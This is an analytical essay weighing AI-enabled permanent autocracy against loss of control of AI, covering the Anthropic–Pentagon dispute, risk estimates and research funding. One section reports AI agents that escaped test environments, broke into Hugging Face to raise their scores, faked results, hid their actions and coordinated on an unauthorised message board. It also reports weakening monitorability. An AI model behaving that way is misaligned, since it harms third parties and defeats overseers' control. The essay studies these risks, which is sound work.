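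### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested who could limit a democratic government's use of AI. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told the company to permit "all lawful uses". Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the negotiations. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could choose and attack targets by itself.

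On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened otherwise to label it a *supply-chain risk*, a supplier whose products might endanger national security, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin noted that these threats contradicted each other, since using the Act implied that the company was essential to national security.

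Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. The next day, the Pentagon's negotiator emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

The case went to two courts because of the two laws. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it, and had shown no good reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its own models. Once Claude runs on military systems, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

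On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. He also relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had given less weight to one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model.

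The courts conflict partly because the two laws are worded differently. The law Lin applied covers the risk that an "adversary" will subvert a system, while the other covers "any person" who might "manipulate" it. Both courts could therefore be right about what Congress wrote, but their accounts of why the government acted are much harder to reconcile.

CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, criticises the majority in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for judging "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress meant to stop deliberate subversion by hostile actors. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

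Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that American companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

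### Who should control military AI?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military decisions. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, made the argument more carefully in a statement. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he said it cannot expect to embed its product in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations", because the people who set the terms of war should answer to the public.

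This argument is serious, and the research on coups supports part of it. Company leaders are among the people Davidson and his co-authors worry about most, and voters cannot remove them. An army that needed permission from a company's chief executive to act would pose a different problem from one that obeyed only the president.

Anthropic did not claim a general right to approve operations. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. The company said Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare and existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. Anthropic also has commercial reasons to want a reputation for caution, although Reuters reports that the company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business.

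The argument about reliability will weaken as AI improves, even though a perfectly reliable robot army would make a coup easier. The argument about surveillance does not depend on Claude making mistakes. A government that promises to use AI only lawfully can still watch everyone if the law permits it.

Neither limit would have done much to stop a determined ruler. Both were contract terms, and Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. Hegseth also told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised these concerns.

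### Would the proposed safeguards work?

Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. Soldiers already have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders, and a model could have a similar one. A narrow rule against arresting legislators or stopping an election would rarely interfere with a foreign war. Vaguer rules would cause more trouble, and the D.C. Circuit majority took seriously the danger of overly constrained AI shutting down mid-operation. Its ruling gives suppliers a reason not to train models to refuse, since the Pentagon can treat trained restrictions as a security risk. Even a well-designed rule would be hard to apply if the president's lawyers had declared the order legal before any court could rule on it.

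Another proposal is to share the strongest models among several independent groups, including different branches of government. Congress could then use AI as good as the president's to examine his administration's actions. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys services for the government, announced a deal to supply Claude to all three branches. But the GSA is part of the executive branch, and it suspended federal agencies' access to Anthropic's models through its platform as soon as Trump gave his order. Congress and the courts would be safer with their own contracts, computers and technical staff.

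Auditors could examine a model, its training data and the code that trained it for hidden loyalties that ordinary tests might miss. They would need to be independent of the company's leaders and have AI good enough to understand the systems they inspect. Getting such AI will be hard if one company is far ahead of everyone else.

Governments could also buy military AI from several companies and ensure that nobody controls enough of it to stage a coup. This would help against one company with a hidden plan, but competition between suppliers also lets a government choose the most obedient one. Similarly, if each company sets its own limits on domestic surveillance, a government can choose the company with the weakest limits. A law passed by Congress would bind the government whichever model it used, and would address Thayer's complaint that private firms were making the rules.

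A leader on the way to seizing power could remove many of these protections. The authors still think they would help, partly because many leaders would consider a coup only if an easy opportunity arose. They also suggest acting early, while powerful people do not know who would benefit from a coup and all have reason to fear one. That seems a good reason to act before armies automate, but we can infer little from it about whether politicians will.

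### Are democracies still safer?

The obvious reply is that a democracy has courts, elections and a free press, while the Chinese Communist Party has already removed most of these checks. Even a badly functioning democracy would have to change a great deal to resemble China. Hadshar also notes that democracies rarely become outright dictatorships.

The Anthropic dispute gives this reply some support. Anthropic sued its own government, former judges and rival companies' employees filed briefs in its favour, and the government had to hand over its internal reasoning. A judge then publicly ruled against the president. According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, a preliminary injunction had already let Anthropic keep working with other agencies by April, though not with the Pentagon.

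But some agencies blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, while the injunction came about a month later and Lin's final ruling took six months. The appeals court also refused to suspend the second designation in April, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court was reluctant to override the Pentagon during a war. A government that wanted to misuse military AI would probably argue for secrecy and deference in similar circumstances.

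Elections may be slow too. At the current rate of progress that METR measures, the time horizon of the best models would grow about 100-fold between one congressional election and the next. Court orders and election results also work only if people carry them out. Coups have been rare in mature democracies, but soldiers and officials there could refuse to help, so that record is weaker evidence about a state that no longer needs them.

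Democracies are safer today mainly because a would-be dictator still has to overcome these checks. They would remain safer only if the checks still worked after the government automated its army and civil service.

### What changes in the case against foreign autocracies

The size of the domestic risk depends on who is likely to lead. Suppose a democracy has a 90% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage and an autocracy has a 10% chance. If the leading democracy then had a one-in-nine chance of becoming an autocracy, the two routes to a dominant autocracy would be equally likely. If the autocracy's chance of leading were 30%, the democracy's chance of becoming an autocracy would have to be about 43% for the two routes to be equally likely. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the further China falls behind, the more of the remaining risk comes from inside the leading democracy.

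A domestic coup could also be more dangerous than China catching up, because the new ruler would start with the lead in AI. Forethought warns that a coup in the leading country could end with the coup's leaders controlling the rest of the world.

An autocracy would still not be a safe owner of frontier AI. People in China and Russia already live without the protections that Americans might lose, and a coup in the United States would not free them. But the case for a democratic lead assumes that the leader will remain a democracy, and fear of China can make that less likely by giving governments a reason to automate their forces quickly, gather the best AI in one secret project and treat an AI supplier's limits on use as disloyalty. A government that took those steps to stay ahead of China would remove the main reasons to trust it with the lead.

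## Is the risk as large as that of losing control of AI?

In most published estimates, losing control of AI is more likely than a permanent world dictatorship. Some estimates have the two almost equally likely, while in others loss of control is about 30 times as likely. But these estimates cover different events over different periods, and all of them involve a lot of guesswork.

### The odds of a permanent dictatorship

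Stephen Clare has given two very different figures in his profile for 80,000 Hours. In an early version, he multiplied three guesses:

- a 10% chance that someone invents an AI system that gives its owner a decisive edge
- a 3% chance that a totalitarian state invents it first, or that the first state to invent it becomes totalitarian
- a 1% chance that this state makes its rule permanent.

The product is 0.003%, or about 1 in 30,000. Some readers thought this was far too low. A later version of the 80,000 Hours profile gives a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible in roughly the next century, a 25% chance that somebody tries it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. That comes to 0.3%, or about 1 in 330, a hundred times higher. The estimate depends heavily on how someone divides up the question. *Why Orwell would hate AI* (80,000 Hours, 2024) puts the chance at "much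 less than 1%", which is consistent with both figures.

The 25% chance that somebody tries looks low, because if the technology existed for decades, at least one of the world's many autocrats would probably want to use it. Raising it to 75% would bring the total to 0.9%. The 5% chance of success is easier to defend, because a would-be world dictator has to overcome rivals with nuclear weapons and AI of their own.

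Bryan Caplan's 5% covers the next thousand years. Spread evenly, it would be about 0.5% per century, which is close to Clare's 0.3%, unless AI concentrates most of the danger in this century.

Clare's calculation counts only regimes that gain a decisive advantage over their rivals, so it leaves out a regime that lasts forever in one country or bloc. David Althaus, who has written about the long-term risks from malevolent leaders, thinks this second case matters more. He agrees that a totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control the whole world, but thinks there may be a more than 1% chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime controls a significant part of humanity's future and causes enormous suffering indefinitely.

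Althaus disputes Clare's assumption that other countries would unite against a totalitarian superpower. Autocracies often help each other, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the Second World War and Russia, China, Iran and North Korea do to some extent today. He estimates that autocracies produce 20% to 25% of the world's output, so a coalition of them might keep roughly that share of the future. He also worries that religious or political fanatics would use AI to punish unbelievers and enforce their own beliefs, however strong the evidence against those beliefs.

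One reply is that today's autocracies have no common ideology, so their alliance may break up as the wartime alliance against Germany did after 1945. Althaus answers that shared hostility to liberal democracy could hold them together as long as democracies remain influential. His extrapolation is crude because it assumes that none of these regimes reforms or falls. But his scenario doesn't require anyone to conquer a nuclear power, which is the hardest step in Clare's.

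### Estimates for loss of control

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) estimated a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%.

Larger groups have given lower or less consistent answers. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Other respondents, who were asked only about such catastrophes resulting from an inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. A narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so these answers are a very rough guide. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median 3% chance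 that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%.

80,000 Hours ranks the risks in the same order as most of these estimates. Hadshar describes a takeover by power-seeking AI as its top problem, and the organisation treats stable totalitarianism as a lower priority because it requires several unlikely steps. Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, disagrees. In an essay opposing AI safety regulation, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

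### What happened in 2026

All these estimates of loss of control are at least three years old, and AI agents have since acted against their developers' wishes many times. In May 2026 METR published a review of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the review documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately went against their users' intentions. Some made up results, escaped from isolated test environments or tried to hide what they had done.

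The best-known incident came in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes how the models tried to cheat by breaking out of the test environment and reaching the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have material related to the test, so they broke into its systems and took information that improved their scores. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that the attacker was another company's AI.

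OpenAI and two independent research organisations, one of them METR, published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). About 1,200 agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

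Experts disagree about what to call this. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, said in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the AI had not "gone rogue", because it was doing what OpenAI had asked and found a way to cheat. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company tests models for deception, asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if nobody can contain this one. Both have a point. The agents were trying to get a better test score and showed no sign of seeking power over anyone, but they committed a crime their developer had not intended and did not stop for days.

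The incident does not meet the stricter definition of loss of control, in which people have no clear way to regain control, because OpenAI eventually intervened. It comes closer to the European Union's looser definition, since OpenAI temporarily could not direct its models reliably. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. Anthropic had already disclosed in April that an internal version of Mythos had gained unauthorised access, which the company discovered when the model emailed a researcher.

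AI systems are also getting harder to supervise. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), conclude that "alignment is not solved" and that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they expected. Companies often use one AI system to check another by reading its actions and its written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that this method is becoming less reliable, partly because models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

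This evidence makes the lowest estimates of the risk of losing control of AI harder to defend. It shows that capable agents sometimes pursue the wrong goal, cooperate with each other while doing so, and get past security measures. It is much weaker evidence on whether a future system could do this permanently.

The evidence for the risk from autocratic control has different gaps from the evidence for loss of control. Dictators already want power and use AI to keep it, but no autocracy leads in AI, and no regime has made itself permanent.

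### A worked comparison

A simple formula shows which assumptions decide the ranking:

autocratic risk = *C* × *L* × *D* × *E* × *V*

*C* is the chance that AI stays controllable. The next three factors are the chances that an autocracy leads in AI, that it turns its lead into dominance, and that its rule endures, each conditional on the earlier steps. *V* is the share of the future's value that humanity would lose. All the inputs below are invented.

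| Input | Cautious case | Pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| *C*: AI stays controllable | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| *L*: an autocracy leads | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| *D*: it achieves dominance | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| *E*: its rule endures | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| *V*: share of value lost | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Autocratic risk** | **0.9%** | **7%** |

*L* has to include the chance that a leading democracy becomes an autocracy, so the cautious value of 0.2 could combine a 10% chance of that with a 10% chance that a foreign autocracy leads. The pessimistic case is harder to justify because it gives the leading autocracy a 50% chance of dominating its rivals, even though disarming a major nuclear power would be hard.

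In both the cautious and the pessimistic case, there is a 10% chance that people lose control of AI. If every loss of control were permanent and destroyed everything of value, the catastrophic risk from losing control would also be 10%, about 12 times the risk from autocracy in the cautious case and 1.4 times in the pessimistic one. But people might recover from some losses of control, as OpenAI did in July. If they recovered from half, the risk would be 5%, less than the 7% risk from autocracy in the pessimistic case.

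The ranking also depends on *C*. If every loss of control were permanent and total, the two risks would be equal when the chance of losing control was about 1% in the cautious case or about 7% in the pessimistic one. Loss of control would be the larger risk in both cases under Ord's 10%, but the smaller one under the superforecasters' 0.38%, although their figure counts only extinction.

Like Clare's, this formula leaves out regimes that last forever without dominating anyone. Adding them would raise the total, but each would usually control a smaller share of the future.

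### How bad would each outcome be?

Extinction is permanent, while even a very stable dictatorship might fall. A misaligned AI that took power without killing everyone could be as hard to remove as a dictator's AI, because it could use the same backups and error correction to preserve its goals. Hadshar doubts that rule by AI is always easy to distinguish from rule by a few people, and thinks neither is obviously much worse.

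80,000 Hours argues that permanent totalitarianism could be worse than extinction, because a future full of misery is worse than no future at all. On that view, *V* is greater than 1. Setting *V* at 1.5 in the pessimistic case raises the autocratic risk to 13.5%, above the 10% for loss of control.

Other outcomes would be milder. Hadshar notes that rulers repress people partly to protect their own power, so a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have less reason to censor or torture. AI might also make everyone rich. If people lived comfortably without political rights, *V* might be only 0.3, and the pessimistic total would fall to 2.7%.

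Hadshar does not find this hopeful argument very convincing, and it has little historical support. Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes killed far more people than was necessary to keep power, and the sort of person who seizes absolute power may well be cruel in other ways. Even a kind dictator could make mistakes permanent. Hadshar asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians as permanent policy. How much this matters depends on what the future could otherwise be. A rich dictatorship would be a modest loss to someone who mainly wants people to live in comfort, but a disaster to someone who expects centuries of further moral progress.

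Whether a future led by the CCP would be much worse than one led by the United States is a separate dispute. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a 2025 online discussion, includes several reasons to prefer the United States. Its voters, courts and press can correct the government while AI is changing society. The Chinese government hides more, so the world might never hear about a dangerous accident. Its treatment of the Uyghurs is also a bad sign of how it would use greater power. These objections are to the party's system of government rather than to Chinese culture, since Taiwan shares much of that culture and is a democracy.

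Others doubted that ordinary people would do better under American leadership. One contributor expected the CCP to share AI's wealth more equally, because American workers have gained little from decades of growth. Another replied that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism" and has been reluctant to help consumers even during recessions.

*China won't win the AI race*, an essay published in June 2026, concludes that a Chinese victory is unlikely and would not be much worse than an American one. It points to American military uses of AI, the US government's treatment of Anthropic, and a Gallup poll in which both countries had negative net approval around the world. The author, a citizen of a US ally, still slightly prefers the United States for that reason, but can see why much of the world would not.

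The strongest argument for the United States is that its voters can still change course. But they can do so only while the country stays a democracy, and a permanent American dictatorship might be no better than a Chinese one.

Policy choices also usually affect the size of the American lead rather than which country has AI. As a contributor to the 2025 discussion pointed out, a policy is more likely to affect whether China builds AGI three to six months after the United States or six to twelve months after. Even if a Chinese-led future would be terrible, a few extra months of American lead are valuable only to the extent that they make that future less likely.

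### Are Chinese laboratories less careful?

If Chinese companies are less careful than American ones, a Chinese lead in AI would raise the risk of losing control as well as the risk of dictatorship. American laboratories publish more safety research and more detailed safety plans than Chinese ones. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+. All three Chinese companies it graded got a D or lower, but so did Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

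Chinese researchers discuss these dangers. A 2024 report by Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, described a debate that sometimes included human extinction but was much less prominent than the American one.

It is harder to show that Chinese models behave worse. Some people fear that training a model to avoid politically sensitive facts will make it better at deception in general. *China won't win the AI race* found no good evidence for this. In one recent comparison of open-weight models, GLM-5 from China's Z.ai had the lowest deception rate, 14.5%, while OpenAI's two open-weight models had rates of 47% and 59%. In LieCraft, a game with hidden roles, an older Claude model was better at deceiving other players than GPT-4o, and both were better at it than any of the Chinese models.

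These tests do not show that Chinese models are safer. The first included no leading closed model from an American company. The second measured how well models could deceive when a game required it, and more capable models tend to be better at most games.

The 2026 incidents are no better as a comparison. METR's 44 cases came from a review of American companies that had agreed to share information, so they don't show what happens inside DeepSeek or Moonshot. Being open about incidents is part of safety, but it makes the more open country look less safe.

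The CCP's fear of losing power may give it a reason to be careful with AI. *China won't win the AI race* argues that the party would see an uncontrollable AI as a threat to its rule, and that it is more willing than Washington to put officials inside companies to watch for one. But those officials might hide bad news, as Soviet officials did at Chernobyl. An American employee could go to the press, whereas China has punished people for making true warnings public.

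American companies have also weakened their promises. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. A Chinese lead would probably still make loss of control somewhat more likely, because fewer people in China work on preventing it, but the evidence is much too weak to show how much more likely.

### How the two risks affect each other

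Efforts to prevent a Chinese victory can make loss of control more likely, because competition is one of the main reasons companies might skimp on safety. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* adds that a race can leave both countries worse off than if neither had raced, even if one gains power over the other. If China believed that the United States was about to build AI capable of dominating the world, it might sabotage the project or, in an extreme case, attack first.

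A single dominant developer would face less pressure to hurry. But the struggle to become that developer could be the most dangerous period, because everyone involved would fear permanent defeat.

Aligned AI would obey whoever controls it, so in the formula a higher *C* lowers the risk of losing control but slightly raises the risk of permanent autocracy. Suppose safety research raised *C* from 0.9 to 0.99 in the pessimistic case. The risk of losing control would fall from 10% to 1%, while the autocratic risk would rise from 7.2% to 7.9%. The total would fall from about 17% to 9%, so the research would be well worth doing. Autocracy would then account for nearly nine-tenths of the remaining risk.

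A ruler who cannot control his AI gains nothing lasting from it. Hadshar suggests that the risk of the AI turning on them could discourage some people from using it to seize power. But that risk would not restrain a ruler who wrongly trusted his AI.

Some measures reduce both risks. Audits for hidden loyalties, for example, could also find goals that arose by accident in training.

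## Is the risk neglected?

People who call this risk neglected may mean that few researchers study permanent AI-enabled autocracy, that the AI safety field gives it too little weight, or that governments ignore it. Few researchers study it, though more do than in 2022. Whether the safety field should give it more weight depends on how likely it is. Governments, especially the US government, worry a great deal about losing to China but much less about permanent dictatorship.

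### People and money

In September 2022, Benjamin Hilton wrote for 80,000 Hours that the organisation knew of nobody working full-time on stable totalitarianism. When Stephen Clare updated its profile, *Stable totalitarianism*, in October 2024, he also knew of nobody whose work focused entirely on the problem. He found many think tanks and research institutes that defend democracy and human rights, and guessed that they spend between $10 million and $100 million a year on somewhat related problems. Their work helps, because a country that stays democratic cannot become a permanent dictatorship. But Clare thought almost none of them had considered that a technological breakthrough could bring back large-scale conquest and make it last.

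A year later, Hadshar counted "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" working on AI-enabled power concentration, with fewer working on it full-time. Part of the increase since 2022 arises because the two counts cover different subjects. Hadshar included anyone trying to stop a small group, including company executives or elected presidents, from using AI to take power, whereas Hilton and Clare asked about totalitarian states.

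As of September 2025, Hadshar knew of only one public round of grants in the area, worth $4 million, though she said more money was available privately. Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* describes the 13 projects the institute funded. Several concern companies, including a series of articles on how AI developers gain political influence and a system for paying the websites whose data they use. The two projects most closely related to permanent autocracy are an index of how AI strengthens authoritarian rule and a project by Formation Research, which had two staff, to forecast which kinds of lock-in are most likely.

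The field grew in 2026. Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)* offered money, advice and introductions to newcomers who applied by 1 February. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* (2026) invited applications until 2 July for grants typically worth $100,000 to $2 million a year, but still said that "not enough people work on it directly". By July, 80,000 Hours listed extreme power concentration as a core problem alongside power-seeking AI. Its archive had 14 items on AI-enabled power grabs and 16 on power-seeking AI, though most of the 14 were podcast interviews, some mainly about other subjects.

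Many more people work on loss of control than on power concentration. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in September 2025, up from 400 in 2022. If "a few dozen" means 36, the number working on power concentration would be about 3% of that. Both figures are rough. The 1,100 includes people working on misuse and other dangers as well as misalignment, and some of those working on power concentration, such as eight at Forethought. One reader said the count missed researchers outside organisations that call themselves AI safety groups. Another said that perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people it listed at his own centre worked on relevant topics.

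The funding gap looks even wider. In 2020 the world spent about $50 million on reducing the worst risks from AI, according to *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*. One funder, Coefficient Giving, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. A single grant of $160 million, to a new alignment organisation called Resolution, is 40 times the size of the Future of Life Institute's whole programme.

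Not all of Coefficient Giving's money goes to preventing loss of control, and some of it helps with both risks, because better security also makes it harder for an insider to tamper with a model. But its total leaves out other donors and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. These problems of definition are too small to explain the difference.

### Existing dictatorships get the least attention

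Most of the new work on power concentration concerns democracies. Longview Philanthropy plans to focus on democracies because influencing how authoritarian governments use AI "seems much less tractable", though it is open to proposals. This reason is sensible, since a lawyer in Washington can propose rules for the Pentagon and might persuade Congress to adopt them, but has no comparable way to influence the Chinese army. One of Longview's 12 priority areas does address foreign autocracies, by encouraging democracies to build enough datacentres to stay well ahead of them.

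The specialists also disagree about which scenario is most worrying. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar says that some of them worry mostly about the head of an AI company taking over the world, and others about a head of state doing so. Some worry less about deliberate plots than about economic changes that would give a few people power without anyone planning it. If so few people are split between these scenarios, only a handful can be working on how an existing autocracy might use AI to make itself permanent.

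Human rights organisations do study existing autocracies. An article in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's website, calls for more transparency and human rights checks in AI supply chains, particularly for companies that sell tools for managing public opinion. It warns that without such rules, companies in open societies could follow the same path as Chinese ones. This kind of work might weaken a dictatorship or slow the spread of its methods. People can do it without assuming that the dictatorship could last forever, and they would not appear in Hadshar's count.

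### Do AI safety researchers give it too little weight?

Some people in the field think the risk is neglected. The post *The fact that an AI arms race would be extremely bad* warns about both an arms race and what looks like a growing alliance of authoritarian states. It complains that people who fear a race "tend to diminish the risks of global authoritarianism", while those who fear authoritarianism tend to favour racing and to think alignment will be fairly easy. It points out that the danger of rushing to build AGI and the hostility of foreign governments are separate questions, so opinions about them have no logical reason to go together. People may be choosing a policy first and then playing down whatever counts against it.

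This is only one person's impression, but others have made similar complaints. A commenter on *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be* says that the field has settled on alignment as the solution and that few people ask "what if we succeeded". Another, on *China won't win the AI race*, complains that the idea of a decisive strategic advantage is "tremendously underexamined" and that most people who discuss it rely on gut feeling.

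But the field has known about the problem for years. Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for AI governance named robust totalitarianism as one of four sources of catastrophic risk from AI, and in 2022 Finnveden and colleagues published a long analysis of lock-in. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be* also describes denying China compute as something AI governance researchers already focus on. These researchers have concentrated mostly on keeping a lead over China rather than on what a permanent regime would need to survive.

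A small field also doesn't prove that people have made a mistake. Clare suggests that perhaps "nobody's working on this problem for a reason", since it may be unlikely and it is hard to see how to influence the rise and fall of empires. Others have considered the risk, though they may have reached the wrong conclusions. Some researchers doubt that Chinese control of AI would be much worse than American control, and some people have compared the probabilities and decided that losing control of AI is the bigger danger.

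### Why do people say so little about it?

**Fear of feeding an arms race** is the reason people give most openly. *Careless talk on US-China AI competition* argues that some ways of discussing the subject hide important truths and support "a conflict-oriented mindset". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that if people keep describing AI as a race, China may feel forced to start racing, if it isn't already. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a US-China race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

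*AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture* adds that countries slightly behind in a technology race have historically taken the greatest risks to catch up. A Chinese government that believed it was about to lose permanently would have more reason to take such risks than one that expected only to lose some chatbot sales. So the claim that the winner could rule forever is more dangerous to spread than ordinary talk of competition. But American politicians already talk about a race, and if researchers stay quiet, more of the explanation will come from AI companies with an interest in the outcome.

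Hadshar has a related worry about power concentration in general, which is that publicising how a small group could take over might give ambitious people ideas, or make them try to seize power before somebody else does. She recommends milder language ("power concentration" instead of "power grabs") and work that would be hard to misuse, such as audits, rather than detailed descriptions of how a takeover could happen. Some of the silence is therefore deliberate, and more may have been written privately than published.

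**Reluctance to name a country** is harder to document, because people seldom announce that they are avoiding a subject. Hadshar says her fictional scenario has no "particular real-world actors in mind". *China won't win the AI race* predicts that Chinese officials will hide bad news about AI, then asks, "is my base model jingoistic?" *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be*, written by an Australian who prefers an American lead, asks whether that preference comes only from having American friends. Checking for such biases is reasonable, and all three writers still discussed the subject. But a writer less sure of the facts might prefer to write about an unnamed "actor" or about something else.

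**Technical training** may also steer people away from this risk. An engineer can test whether a model lies, but not whether a party would lose control of its army over the next century. This explanation is weaker now than it was in 2022. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the number of people doing non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, rose from 100 to 500 in three years, while the number doing technical research doubled to 600. Nearly half the field could now work on political questions without retraining.

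People working on this risk would still need to know about the politics of particular countries, and AI researchers and China scholars are mostly different people. *Local detours on a narrow path*, which examines how a proposed AI treaty might fail in China, says that research on AI governance too often treats states as "abstract geopolitical variables", and that reading it keeps raising the question "how would this go down in Zhongnanhai", the compound in Beijing where China's leaders work. 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* encourages more people to build expertise on China for this reason.

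AI researchers and China scholars can each miss what the other group knows. AI researchers who meet Chinese colleagues with similar fears of catastrophe may conclude that their countries want the same thing. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports such meetings but warns that the party's political goals remain central to its plans for AI and limit what Chinese scientists and companies can do. It adds that some of what the Chinese state means by AI safety is "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". A China scholar would already know this but might not have considered an AI system that keeps enforcing those goals after every current leader has died.

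**The belief that alignment comes first** is the most serious substantive reason for giving autocratic control less attention. On this view, if nobody can control advanced AI, it does not matter who builds it. *The fact that an AI arms race would be extremely bad* calls a race under those conditions a "suicide race", and a commenter on *China won't win the AI race* describes the competitors as fighting for "the privilege of killing everyone".

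This is a good argument for putting most of the effort into alignment, but not all of it. Nobody knows yet whether alignment will succeed. If it does, whoever controls the most powerful systems could start using them immediately, and there might be no time left to write laws about who commands a robot army. The two problems also need partly different people. A constitutional lawyer who works on limiting presidential power would not usually have worked on interpretability instead.

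### Washington's interest in China

An obvious objection to the claim that the risk is neglected is that American politicians often talk about the Chinese threat. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes two senators at a hearing in May 2025. Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". A House Republican told another hearing that the United States was in an AI arms race with China. In his farewell address in January 2025, President Biden said that America, not China, must lead the world in developing AI.

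Officials seem to have been even more focused on China in private. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an Axios column which reported that every background conversation with Biden's senior team came back to China. The officials worried about misinformation and lost jobs, but they mainly wanted to stop China from "beating us to the AI punch".

People also use this argument against slowing AI down. A forum user replying to DMMF, in *What are the arguments that support China building AGI*, calls "China will, and then we lose" one of the most common objections. These quotations can't show how often politicians use the argument compared with others, which would take a count of speeches or bills. But they do show that leading members of both parties use it, and few of the risks that philosophers call neglected get that kind of attention.

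Clare considers an objection to his own view, that governments also spend heavily on defending themselves against autocracies. NATO countries spent almost $1.2 trillion on their armed forces in 2023, and the US State Department employs 13,000 Foreign Service members, some of whose work supports democracy abroad. If 0.1% of that military spending made a permanent dictatorship less likely, that would be $1.2 billion a year, more than Coefficient Giving's target for 2026. Clare accepts that extra work by a few researchers would then look much less valuable.

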